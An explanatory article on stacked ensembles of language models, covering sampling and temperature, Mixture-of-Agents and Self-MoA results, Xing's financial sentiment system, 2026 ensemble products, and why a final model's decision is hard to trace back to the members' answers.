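# Language-model ensembles in which a final model decides, and why their decisions are hard to trace

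## What a stacked ensemble of language models is

A language model is a program trained on text that produces text in reply to a prompt. An ensemble is a group of such models, or of repeated runs of one model, that answer the same question, plus a method for combining their answers into one result. Each run that contributes an answer is called a member. In a stacked ensemble, the method is a language model, called the final model, which reads the members' answers and gives the result. For example, the search company Perplexity has a feature called Model Council that runs one question on three models at once and then has a separate model review their answers, according to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026).

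For example, five members might rate the same restaurant review from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive), with four returning 5 and one returning 1. *A Simple Ensemble Strategy for LLM Inference* (Niimi, 2025) describes a nearly identical setup, in which a small 2024 model from Meta rated each of 1,000 Yelp reviews five times, and lists 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 as a possible pattern. Niimi took the median, the middle value of the sorted ratings, which is 5 for this pattern. A final model given the same five ratings might or might not return 5.

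### One prompt, several answers

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, which a procedure uses to pick one token. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats. Niimi prompts the model for a single digit, so it goes through these steps only once.

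The picking procedure can be greedy, which means that it always takes the most probable token, or it can sample, which means that it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the leaders. If z_i is the raw score of token i and T the temperature, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A high temperature shrinks the differences between scores and makes low-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen (Xiao and Zhu, *Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2026). A low temperature does the opposite. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through the formula for four tokens with raw scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. In the table, those tokens stand for the ratings 5, 4, 3 and 1 (2 is omitted for brevity), and the last two columns extend the arithmetic to five independent runs.

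| Temperature | Rating 5 | Rating 4 | Rating 3 | Rating 1 | All five runs give 5 | At least one run gives 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 50% | under 1% |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 2% | 34% |

One model with one set of scores will occasionally output a 1 by chance, so a lone 1 among four 5s doesn't necessarily come from a different reading of the review.

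The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a stream of random-looking numbers. The same seed gives the same stream. Niimi made five ensemble members from one model by running it with seeds 1 to 5. Other designs get more variety by using different models or by giving each member its own instructions.

A run often isn't repeatable even with a fixed seed or a temperature of zero (which software treats as greedy picking). Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum, and that order depends on which other requests the machine is processing at the same time. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), when two tokens are nearly tied for first place, a difference in the last digit is enough to swap them. In a September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism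 in LLM Inference*, the company Thinking Machines Lab reported running one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different completions. This variation makes it harder to check an ensemble by running it again.

### Why several answers may be better than one

Suppose that 5 is the right rating and the temperature is 1. A single run gives that rating 64% of the time. In a set of five runs, at least three give it 74% of the time, so taking the majority rating raises accuracy by ten percentage points with the same model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that even if a model is correct in only 30% of its runs, the correct answer can still be the most common one if the wrong answers are spread over many values. The guide also cites a gain in accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics problems when researchers took the most frequent of 40 answers from PaLM,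 a Google model from 2022.

More runs can also make a wrong answer look more reliable. If the right rating for this review is 4, the model's scores wrongly favour 5, and repeating the run will only make 5 look more certain, because repetition averages out chance errors but not errors the model makes consistently.

The members therefore have to differ for an ensemble to be useful. Niimi (2025), in *Stable LLM Ensemble*, tested this on restaurant reviews, giving each of five members a different sample review with its rating as a guide. When the samples were chosen to represent the whole collection, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.5 lowered the members' average accuracy from 0.707 to 0.610, with one member falling to 0.275, but raised the accuracy of their median rating from 0.714 to 0.762. Raising the temperature did not help when the samples were chosen at random, as the median's accuracy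 fell from 0.735 to 0.718.

These results come from a small, now old model. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) revisited repeated sampling with newer models and found that the gains level off early and that accuracy sometimes drops at high sample counts. A model that is nearly always right gives nearly identical answers, so combining them adds little. The case for an ensemble today is therefore stronger on hard questions, and probably when its members are different models with different weaknesses.

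### Three places to combine models

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, sort ensembles by when the combination happens.

A system can choose among the models before running them. A router, usually a small trained program, sends the question to the model it predicts will do best, often taking cost into account. In the restaurant example, one model rates the review and the other four do not run.

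Models can be combined while they generate text. At each step, the ensemble averages the models' probabilities for the next token into one distribution and picks a token from it, and all the models continue from that token. If one of two models gives the rating 5 a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4, the average is 0.5. Because different models split text into different tokens, engineers must first map the vocabularies onto each other.

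Models can also be combined after they run, using their finished answers. Chen and colleagues separate methods that select one answer from methods that give a chosen subset to a generative model, which writes a new answer. They trace the second kind to LLM-Blender, a 2023 system with one component trained to rank the answers and another trained to fuse the best of them. They also include cascades among the methods applied after the run. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and a stronger one runs only if that answer looks doubtful.

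*Merge, Ensemble, and Cooperate!* (2024) had already used the before, during and after division. *Ensemble Learning for Large Language Models in Text and Code Generation* (Ashiga, Jie and colleagues, 2025) instead lists seven families, including weight merging, which averages the internal parameters of several models into a single new model. Chen and colleagues treat weight merging as a neighbouring problem, along with "collaboration", in which models take on distinct roles and exchange messages. A stacked ensemble of assigned specialists is therefore a borderline case in their scheme.

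The stage at which an ensemble combines its models strongly affects whether each model's contribution can be identified. Routing produces a single model's answer, so there are no contributions to separate. Merging the models' probabilities produces one text that no model wrote alone. Only combining after the models have finished can leave a full set of complete answers to store and later compare with the result.

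### A stated formula or another model

Write x for the question (here the review and the instruction to rate it) and y1, ..., yk for the answers of k members. A fixed rule is a stated formula g:

result = g(y1, ..., yk)

The median is one such formula, and the majority vote, which takes the most frequent answer, is another. A final model A works on more:

result = A(x, y1, ..., yk)

The final model receives the review, x, as well as the five members' answers, so it can choose a rating without relying on those answers. The median uses only the members' ratings and would turn 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 into 5 whatever the customer had written. A fixed rule like the median also needs each answer to be a label, one of a few allowed values, whereas a final model can read five paragraphs of reasons.

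A is also a model run, so its output can vary with sampling and rounding. The same review and the same five ratings may yield 5 on one run and 4 on another. Strictly, the notation should include the random draw as a further input to A. Some designs, such as Mixture-of-Agents, repeat the combining step across several layers of models, with each layer reading the outputs of the one before.

### Where the word "stacking" comes from

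The term "stacked" is older than language models. In *Stacked Generalization*, Wolpert (1992) proposed combining several prediction programs by training another program on their guesses.

To apply Wolpert's procedure to the reviews, we start with a collection whose correct ratings are known. We set one review aside, train the five members on the rest, and record their guesses for the review they have not seen, along with its correct rating. Setting the review aside is essential, because a member tested on its own training examples would look more accurate than it is. Repeating this for every review produces a table in which each row pairs five guesses with the correct rating. We then train the combiner, which Wolpert called the level 1 generalizer (the members are level 0), on this table. If the fifth member usually rates two stars too low, the table shows it and the combiner can correct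 for it. To rate a new review, we train the members on the whole collection, and the combiner turns their guesses into a rating.

Wolpert pointed out that a plain average is a special case of stacking in which the combiner ignores the table. Picking the member with the best record is another special case. He called such combiners "extraordinarily dumb" and expected better ones to improve results. In his scheme, the combiner could receive the question as well as the members' guesses, and further levels could be added on top. He also conceded that choosing the members, combiner and inputs was "black art". *Issues in Stacked Generalization* later addressed this problem and found that a combiner does best when it receives the members' confidence along with their predictions.

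Researchers still use stacking in this original sense, with language models as the members. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a study of whether company reports meet accounting standards, three language models supply probabilities for each label, and a conventional program made of 777 decision trees, trained on human-labelled cases, makes the final decision. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025) uses the same type of combiner. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) found that trained combiners of several models' forecasts scored better than each individual model and the classical pooling methods.

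A prompted final model has the same place in the architecture but is not trained on a table of the members' past answers. It receives an instruction and the members' current answers as text. Unless somebody writes the members' past errors into the prompt, it has no information showing, for example, that the fifth member always rates low. The weight it gives each answer depends on its general training and on how the answers are worded.

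*The Majority is not always right* (2025) trained a language model to combine candidate solutions. On all four sets of problems, the trained model scored higher than the same model did when it was only prompted to combine them, for instance 70.7 against 63.6 on one set and 32.1 against 27.9 on another. All the candidates came from one fixed model, so the combiner could learn to judge solutions but could not learn the habits of different ensemble members.

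### What "traceable" means

In the April 2025 paper, Niimi preferred the median partly because feeding several inferences into another language model, as stacked designs do, "further increases the black-box nature of the model" and makes it hard to see how individual predictions contribute to the output.

A result is traceable when an outsider can work out from the record how each member's answer contributed to it. A careful operator would record the question, the members' answers, the rule for combining them or the final model's prompt, and the result.

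If five member models rate a review 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, the median is 5. An outsider can recompute it and work out how different ratings would have changed it. Without the 1 it would still be 5, and two of the 5s would have to fall to lower it. If a final model instead returns 4 for the same ratings, the record is consistent with several explanations. The model may have averaged the ratings to 4.2 and rounded. It may have based its rating on a complaint about slow service in the review, and would have returned 4 without any members. Or the fifth member's stated reasons may have pulled the rating down. The 1 would have affected the result to a different degree in each case.

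Traceability is separate from understanding the inside of a single model. Explaining why the fifth member gave a 1 would require understanding its billions of numerical parameters. But anyone can trace how the five scores produced the median without that explanation, just as a clerk can count ballots without knowing why people voted as they did.

The property also comes in degrees. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) recommends a conventional trained combiner over a language-model judge, partly because the combiner is more transparent. This recommendation is reasonable, within limits. Nobody will follow 777 decision trees by eye, but someone who has the trees and their inputs can change one member's probabilities, rerun the calculation and see exactly how much that member's answer affected the result.

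## How the final model turns several answers into one

In a stacked ensemble, a program pastes the members' answers into one prompt with the question and an instruction, then sends it to the final model. The program assigns no numerical weights to the answers, so any weighing happens inside the final model as it processes the prompt.

### Seven readings of one message

*Designing Heterogeneous LLM Agents for Financial Sentiment Analysis* (Xing, 2025) presents a stacked ensemble that labels financial news and social media posts as positive, negative or neutral. Its seven members are runs of the same language model with different instructions. Xing took the idea from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who described the mind as a collection of simple parts and an emotion as a pattern of active and inactive parts.

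Earlier research had sorted the mistakes that sentiment programs make on financial text into six types. Xing wrote instructions for five of them and skipped the sixth, unfamiliar words, because language models handle those well. The other two instructions ask the member to think like a particular kind of investor. The phrases in the last column are invented examples.

| Member | What the instruction directs it to | A phrase it might catch |
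|---|---|---|
| Mood | Verb forms for things that have not happened | "would have doubled by now" |
| Rhetoric | Sarcasm, negated claims and similar devices | "another brilliant quarter of losses" |
| Speaker | The writer's own sentiment, not a third party's | "analysts love it, I don't" |
| Topic | The share or subject in question, not other entities | "up only because its rival collapsed" |
| Outside references | Times, prices and facts left unsaid | "back to where it was in March" |
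| Institutional investor | Long-term, fundamental effects | "the new factory opens next year" |
| Individual investor | Price changes and technical indicators | "just broke its 50-day average" |

The system follows the general formula for a final model, result = A(x, y1, ..., yk), with the message as x and the seven replies as y1 to y7. Each member receives the post, a question about its sentiment, and its own instruction. For example, given the invented post "Great, another quarter of record losses", the rhetoric member might reply that "great" is sarcastic and the post negative, while the individual-investor member might reply that the post mentions no price movement and is neutral. No member receives another's reply. The program then joins the seven replies into one text and gives it to the final model as "additional opinions from experts", along with the post, its source, and the question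 whether the sentiment is positive, negative or neutral. One post therefore takes eight model runs. The design allows the members several rounds before the final model answers, but Xing reports results for only one.

The final prompt contains no rule for settling disagreements and no instruction to count the labels. It describes all seven members as experts, including those with nothing relevant to report. Xing suspects that a member told to look at one aspect becomes a worse judge of the whole message, which would make a count unreliable. For the invented post, the final model has to give weight to the remark about sarcasm and disregard the one about prices. The stored replies would include both remarks but would not show which one determined the decision.

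The members' replies also vary in detail. BLOOMZ, the smallest model Xing tried, often returned a label with little justification, so its final model had little information beyond the vote count. Larger models wrote fuller analyses. In between 0.1% and 1% of replies, the final model returned something like "mixed sentiment" instead of a label, and Xing substituted a label chosen at random.

### Layers of models

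Xing's system handles one task with three possible answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, designed a stacked ensemble for any written request. They started from the observation that a language model tends to write a better answer when its prompt includes other models' answers, even if those answers are worse than the one it would write alone. They reasoned that if one round of this helps, more rounds might help further.

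Their default version uses six models with downloadable weights, all from 2024 or earlier, in this order:

1. The six models each answer the user's question independently.
2. The same six models each receive the question and all six answers from the first layer, and each writes a new answer.
3. One model, Qwen1.5-110B from the Chinese company Alibaba, receives the question and the six answers from the second layer and writes the result.

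That makes 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 model runs for one question. To write the design as a formula, let x be the question, A_{i,j} the j-th of the n models in layer i, and y_{i,j} that model's answer. C stands for the combining prompt, filled in with the question and the previous layer's answers:

y_{1,j} = A_{1,j}(x)

y_{i,j} = A_{i,j}(C(x, y_{i−1,1}, ..., y_{i−1,n})), for every later layer i

The last layer has only one model, and its answer is the result. Each layer after the first receives the original question and the previous layer's answers, but no earlier answers. A fact from a first-layer answer can therefore reach the final model only if a second-layer model repeats it or supplies it independently. All six second-layer models receive all six first-layer answers, so there are 36 pairs in which a first-layer answer can affect a second-layer one.

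Every layer uses the same combining prompt. It contains a numbered list of the answers, described as the work of various open-source models, and an instruction to write one high-quality response. It also includes a warning that some of the information may be biased or wrong, with an instruction to evaluate it critically. The response "should not simply replicate the given answers", a requirement that pushes the final model away from the members' wording. As in Xing's system, the final model must work out which answers deserve more weight.

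Wang and colleagues tested the design mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a version of GPT-4 compares the system's answer with one from a fixed reference model, also a version of GPT-4, and estimates how likely a reader is to prefer the system's answer. The win rate is the average of these estimates, corrected for the evaluator's bias toward long answers. The 13-run system reached 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship.

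Most of the gain came from the first combination. Qwen1.5-110B had a win rate of 43.9% alone and 61.3% when it combined the six members' first answers, which took seven runs instead of one. Adding a layer in between raised the win rate to 65.1% and the number of runs to thirteen. Each layer also adds delay, since the user sees nothing until the last model begins to write.

### Selecting an answer or writing a new one

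A final model can select an answer by naming one member's answer, which the program returns unchanged, or it can write a new text that may draw on several answers or none. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods using the same final model. For selection, they prompted the model to give only the identifier of the best answer. Writing had a clearly higher win rate, and they infer that the final model does more than find the best answer and repeat it.

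In one example, a user wants to talk about the song "Smooth". One member's answer included its twelve weeks at the top of the American chart, another's included the fact that it was a collaboration between Rob Thomas and the guitarist Carlos Santana, and the final model's answer combined both facts. The final model, Qwen1.5-110B, was also a member, and the combined answer kept much of the wording of its earlier one. The evaluator gave the combined answer a preference score of 0.99, but it gave the answer with the chart fact the same score, so selecting that answer would have done as well here. Writing a new answer is better than selecting one when no single answer is good enough, because selection can never do better than the best member.

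These comparisons measure which open-ended prose a GPT-4 evaluator prefers, and it is likely to prefer a text that combines the members' good points. The comparisons are weaker evidence about questions with one correct answer. When the result has to be a label, the two methods are nearly the same, because writing "negative" has the same effect as selecting a member that answered "negative". They differ only when the final model returns a label that no member gave, such as a rating of 4 when the members returned 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1.

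A result is much easier to trace when the final model selects one answer than when it writes a new one. With selection, readers can see which member supplied every word, although not why the final model preferred that answer. A newly written result mixes its sources, so Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the members by counting the short word sequences that the result shared with each answer. They found more overlap with the answers the evaluator preferred. But overlap is weak evidence of influence, because if four members state the same fact, a result that includes it overlaps with all four, and the final model might have produced the fact without them.

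Wang and colleagues argue that Mixture-of-Agents makes models easier to interpret because the intermediate outputs are in natural language. Someone who stores all the runs can read twelve complete answers before the result, which is more than a single model offers, but still has to guess how the last model used them.

### How much depends on the last model

Wang and colleagues also kept the six members fixed and used each of the six in turn as the final model, with no layer in between. The table shows each model's win rate in that position beside its score when it answers alone. The solo score for DBRX comes from *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which later repeated part of the experiment.

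| Model | Alone | As final model over the same six members | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B | 43.9% | 61.3% | 17.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 36.6% | 59.3% | 22.7 |
| WizardLM 8x22B | 51.3% | 52.9% | 1.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 30.9% | 48.4% | 17.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4% | 45.0% | 10.6 |
| DBRX | 25.4% | 41.5% | 16.1 |

Changing only the final model moved the win rate by almost 20 points. With DBRX as the final model, the ensemble scored lower than WizardLM alone, even though WizardLM's answer was in the prompt. When Wang and colleagues instead kept Qwen1.5-110B as the final model and varied the model that supplied the members' answers, the win rate ranged from 53.3% to 63.8%, a spread about half as large.

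A model's score when answering alone poorly predicted how well it combined answers. WizardLM was the best of the six models alone but gained almost nothing from combining six answers. Llama 3 was the second most useful source of members' answers, at 60.6%, but the second worst final model. Combining seems to be a separate skill, and some later systems train the final model specifically for it. These models are now outdated, so the ranking has no practical use. But final models given the same members' answers can produce results of very different quality, so a record of those answers alone explains only part of the outcome.

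### Six answers from one model

Wang and colleagues recommended using a varied group of models. In their test, answers from six different models led to a win rate of 61.3%, compared with 56.7% for six samples from one model. Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found the opposite. They gave six samples from WizardLM to the same final model, with the same combining prompt, and reached 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the six different models. They call this single-source version Self-MoA.

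The choice of the repeated model probably explains the conflict. Wang and colleagues report 56.7% for a single source, which is also their figure for Qwen1.5-110B as the supplier of answers, so they most likely sampled that model. When WizardLM supplied the answers, they reported 63.8%, which is the top of the range and higher than the mixed group's score.

To explain the advantage, Li and colleagues measured two properties of a group of members. Quality, q, is the members' average accuracy. Diversity, d, is a score that estimates how many effectively different answers the group gives. On each of three tests (general knowledge, predicting what short programs do, and competition mathematics), they tried about 70 groups of six, varying the models and the temperature, and fitted the ensemble's performance t to the line

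t = α·q + β·d + γ

with q and d rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation for each.

| Test | α (quality) | β (diversity) | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 2.6 | 1.8 | 77% |
| Program behaviour | 4.5 | 1.4 | 69% |
| Mathematics | 4.7 | 2.8 | 76% |

The coefficients for quality and diversity are both positive on every test, so more diversity helps if quality stays the same. Quality rarely does stay the same, because adding different models usually means adding weaker ones, and performance is more sensitive to quality than to diversity. WizardLM's solo score was more than seven points above the next best model's, so replacing the other five models with WizardLM raised quality a lot, though it reduced diversity.

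The same reasoning implies that mixing should help when models are about equally good and have different strengths. Li and colleagues found only limited support for this. They combined the three tests into one, and each of three models was best at one part. The best of 13 mixtures scored 60.04, compared with 59.69 for six samples of the model with the highest overall average. Sampling only the best model for each part scored 62.73, but this requires the operator to know which kind of question is coming, which isn't possible in many applications.

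Combining answers may add little to accuracy. In one set of mathematics results, a specialised model solved 69.57% of the problems alone and 69.80% when it combined several of its own answers. When a general model of the same size combined the specialist's answers, the score fell to 68.42%. A final model that is weaker than its members at the task can give a wrong answer even when it has received correct ones.

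Every model also has a limit on how much text it can take in, and for one of the models that Li and colleagues used, four answers already filled the space. Their sequential version works through the answers in batches. The prompt has six slots, three for copies of the combined answer so far and three for new answers. The final model writes an updated combined answer, which fills the first three slots in the next step, and this continues until no new answers remain. The repeated copies are deliberate and bias the model towards what it has already assembled.

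Li and colleagues tried the sequential version on two tests, with 6 to 30 samples. It did about as well as combining everything at once, and neither version improved steadily as samples were added. When they introduced a second model after 30 samples from the first, accuracy rose by about two points if the second model was equally good and fell by more than 1.5 points if it was weaker. The order of the answers also matters in the sequential version, because an early answer is rewritten many times before the final result, while a late one appears in the last prompt in its original words.

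Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) question whether quality and diversity are enough to choose members by. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, they argue that a member's value depends on the information the final model already has, and they prove this with a constructed example. The final model has one private bit, two members report one bit each, and the correct answer is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each member alone is right only half the time, and even their two bits together give no information about the answer, but combined with the final model's bit they determine it. Selecting members by past accuracy would instead choose two others that are each right 80% of the time, but with that pair the final model is right at most 90% of the time.

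Zhang and colleagues concede that the case is artificial, but they found a milder version on competition mathematics. With each final model they tried, the member that helped most was not the most accurate one, and it was sometimes weak on its own. Adding an inaccurate member could also lower the ensemble's accuracy. Testing every group is impractical, since there are 15,504 ways to choose 5 members from 20. They build the group one member at a time, using a few hundred questions with known answers to estimate how much each candidate would add to the members already chosen.

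### Products in 2026

Several companies now sell stacked ensembles or similar systems. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models through a single interface, released one named Fusion on June 13, 2026, according to its product page, *Fusion*. The user sends a request to the calling model, which decides whether to consult a panel. If it does, up to eight panel members (three by default) answer in parallel, each with access to web search. Another model, which OpenRouter calls the analyst, compares their answers without merging them. It lists agreements, contradictions, points that only some members covered, points that only one raised, and topics that all of them missed. The calling model receives this analysis and writes the final answer.

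Fusion therefore adds two model runs after the members answer, and one model can fill several roles. According to OpenRouter's *Fusion Router* documentation from June, the calling model is also the analyst by default, and it may be one of the members too. With three members, a request costs roughly four to five times as much as a single answer.

*Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, a June 2026 post by Thomas on OpenRouter's own site, reports tests on 100 research tasks from the DRACO benchmark. A judge model graded the answers against about 39 criteria per task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 combined the answers in every ensemble below.

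| Members | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% |
| Two runs of Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% |

These results fit Li and colleagues' account of quality and diversity. Combining two runs of one model produced most of the gain, and replacing one run with a different model of similar strength added two more points. The much weaker third model added less than one point. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of tests with Claude Opus 4.7, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed the overall score, from 66.0% to 65.9%. The addition raised the score by 2.4 points on academic tasks and lowered it by 2.7 points on general knowledge.

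Thomas attributes much of the improvement from two runs of the same model to combining their answers. The comparison can't establish this because the ensemble also did more research. Each member and the analyst had its own allowance of web searches, and the post suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 would score higher with a larger allowance. A fairer test would have given the single model as many searches as the whole ensemble.

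There is less evidence for tasks other than research. *Model Fusion*, a page from LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to language models, reports that an ensemble completed 14 of 21 coding tasks, while a single model completed 9. Each set-up was run once, and the page describes the result as directional. It also advises against using the ensemble when a user is waiting for a reply.

Products differ in how much users can find out about this process. According to OpenRouter's *Fusion* documentation, the calling model receives the panel's full answers together with the analysis, which lists contradictions and points that only some members raised, with the names of the models involved. OpenRouter says a developer's program can also receive the analysis and a list of members that failed to answer, and users can look up which models ran. This record is fairly detailed, but the analysis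 is itself written by a language model and may misreport the panel's answers. It also covers only what the members wrote, not which points the calling model then used. If the analyst fails, the tool still reports success but leaves out the analysis, and the calling model writes from the panel's answers, so two requests to the same product may go through different procedures.

Microsoft offers two designs in Researcher, a tool that writes research reports for holders of its Copilot licences. In the default design, Critique, one model drafts the report and a second revises it, according to the company's blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). Because there is only one draft, Critique is closer to editing than to an ensemble. In the other design, Model Council, a GPT model and a Claude model each write a complete report, and a third model summarises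 where the reports agree, where they differ and what each contributes. Both full reports remain available beside the summary, so the user can check it against them line by line before choosing one report or combining the two.

Perplexity's feature, also named Model Council, combines the members' answers more fully. According to Castellano's *What is Model Council?*, its final model resolves them into one answer that shows where they agree and where they differ. The same model that settles a disagreement also reports it to the user.

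Operators who run the software themselves can keep more records. In June 2026, vLLM Semantic Router, a program that directs requests among models, gained a similar function, with a panel, a judge and one combined answer. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) presents it as a way to keep the configuration and the logs of each step inside the operator's own system. These logs can show exactly which texts the final model received, but not how it used them.

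## Why the decision is hard to trace back to the members

Niimi objects that stacking obscures the members' contributions, but only in a sentence or two of the April 2025 paper's literature review. In October, Niimi made the same objection only to Xing's financial system, and added that somebody has to choose the members' specialities by hand and may introduce bias in doing so. Niimi's experiments didn't test a stacked ensemble or measure interpretability, so the objection is based on reasoning about how these systems work, and its strength depends on evidence from other researchers.

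### The two systems behind the objection

The April paper cites two works as examples of stacking. One is Xing's. The other is not a stacked ensemble. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Learning for Heterogeneous Large Language Models with Deep Parallel Collaboration*, present DeePEn, which merges the models' next-token probabilities while they generate text. To reconcile their vocabularies, DeePEn describes each token by its similarity to the tokens that all the vocabularies share, which puts the models' predictions on a common scale. It then averages them:

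r̄ = α_1·r_1 + ... + α_N·r_N

Here r_i is model i's prediction on the common scale, and α_i is its weight. A short numerical search converts the average back into one model's vocabulary and so determines the next token.

The weights are stated numbers. They are equal in one version, and in another each model's weight is proportional to the margin by which it beats random guessing on a set of practice questions. With four options per question, models that are right 65% and 45% of the time would get weights of two thirds and one third. An operator who stores the predictions can recompute the average at every step. DeePEn is instead hard to trace because no member writes a complete answer of its own to compare with the result.

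That leaves Xing's system as the only real example supporting the objection, and Xing published enough of the system's records for readers to examine how it reached some of its decisions.

### Five published decisions

Xing prints shortened replies from all seven members for five news headlines. All five are selected cases in which the final model gave the correct label and a single run without members did not. The table paraphrases the headlines.

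| Case | Headline | Members' readings | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Berkshire applies to raise its stake in Wells Fargo | 5 positive, 2 neutral | Positive |
| 2 | Taylor Wimpey and Ashtead lift the London market, Barclays falls | 4 mixed, 1 negative, 1 neutral, 1 positive | Negative |
| 3 | Gold smuggling declines as demand softens | 4 negative, 2 neutral, 1 positive | Negative |
| 4 | India's market regulator says a property scheme is not a collective investment scheme | 5 negative, 2 neutral | Negative |
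| 5 | An analyst expects that Whirlpool may reach 450–475 | 4 neutral, 3 positive | Neutral |

In four cases, the final model returned the most common reading, as a plurality vote would have done. This doesn't show that the model counted the readings. In the Whirlpool case, the mood member's output included the remark that "may" marks the forecast as uncertain, and the final model could have relied on that remark alone.

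In Case 2, by contrast, the mood, topic, outside-references and individual-investor members all gave, in effect, the same answer, that the news was good for two companies and bad for the third. The speaker member gave a neutral answer, describing the headline as a plain report of market movements. The institutional-investor member's answer cited growth in construction and weakness in banking and was "cautiously optimistic", which Xing records as positive. Only the rhetoric member gave a negative answer, and its stated reason was that the headline emphasizes Barclays' fall more than the two rises.

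The most common reading, "mixed", was not among the three labels that the final prompt allowed. The next table shows the result of applying several simple rules to the seven readings.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the most common reading | Mixed, which is not an allowed label |
| Drop the mixed readings, then take the most common | Three-way tie |
| Split each mixed reading into half positive and half negative | Tie, 3 positive to 3 negative |
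| Treat mixed as neutral, then take the most common | Neutral |
| Score positive 1, negative −1 and the rest 0, then take the average or the median | 0, or neutral |

None of these rules yields "negative" unless a tie-break favours it. A weighted vote could, if the rhetoric member counted for more than the others, but Xing's program assigns no weights, and someone who chose them afterwards could justify any of the three labels. Counting arguments instead of labels doesn't help, because six of the seven replies mention both the rises and the fall.

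Xing describes both the four members' "mixed" answers and the final "negative" label as correct, but doesn't explain how the final model got from one to the other. The final model may have adopted the rhetoric member's argument, or it may have given more weight to the bad news than to the good news, both of which appear in the same six replies. It probably did not rely on the headline alone, since Xing indicates that a single run given only the headline tends to read it as positive. If so, the replies together changed the answer, but the record doesn't show how much each reply contributed.

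The five cases also give little indication of how often the final model departs from the vote. On a set of 2,264 financial news sentences, the ensemble built on GPT-3.5 was right 81.25% of the time, compared with 65.12% for a majority vote among members with the same seven instructions. The two methods must therefore have given different results on at least 16% of the sentences, or about 365 of them. Some of those sentences may have had no majority, so the differences may not all be overrides, but the final model was clearly doing something other than counting votes.

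### Reasons as well as labels

Because a final model reads the members' reasons, two sets of answers with identical labels can lead to different results.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of such reasons. They asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, such as medical scans and charts. Each model received the image, the question and one answer, which it rated on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The researchers kept the answer the same and varied the text beside it. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones.

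| Text beside the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

On average, the explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, without clearly changing how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary justifications had as much effect as persuasive ones. Of the wrong answers that a judge had rated definitely incorrect, it accepted between 36% and 39% once they came with a plausible explanation, but only 10% when they came with generic filler text, so the content of the explanation matters as well as its presence.

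Not every model reacted this way. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rejected at least slightly more of the wrong answers when explanations were present, although Luna became more lenient on a separate set of questions. The judges also evaluated one answer at a time, whereas a final model compares several, and the effects of competing explanations may partly cancel out. The experiment still gives a good reason to doubt that labels alone can account for a final model's decision. A member that gives a fluent justification may have more influence than one that returns the same label without one.

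The way a member phrases its claim can matter too. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), researchers showed claims about the verdict to models that judge other AI systems' work. Claiming that a particular fault was present changed the verdict far more than asking the model to check for that fault. The effect was largest when the claim came with the name of a domain expert and smallest when it came from an earlier language-model judge. On four of five datasets, claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than claims of success did.

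Xing's final prompt presents every reply as an expert's opinion, which may give all seven more weight. The results would also fit Case 2, in which a plain negative reading prevailed over a hedged positive one. But a single decision can't confirm that explanation, and the members' replies differed in many other ways.

### The final model's own answer

Because the final model also reads the question, it may reach an answer of its own, which does not appear in the record.

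The decision is hardest to trace when the final model agrees with most members. Suppose that four members rate a restaurant review 5, one rates it 1, and the final model returns 5. It may have followed the four, or it may have judged the review itself and would have returned 5 without any members. The stored texts are the same in either case, so agreement with the majority is weak evidence that the majority influenced the decision. An override is also weak evidence of no influence, because the final model may have considered the majority's reasons before rejecting them.

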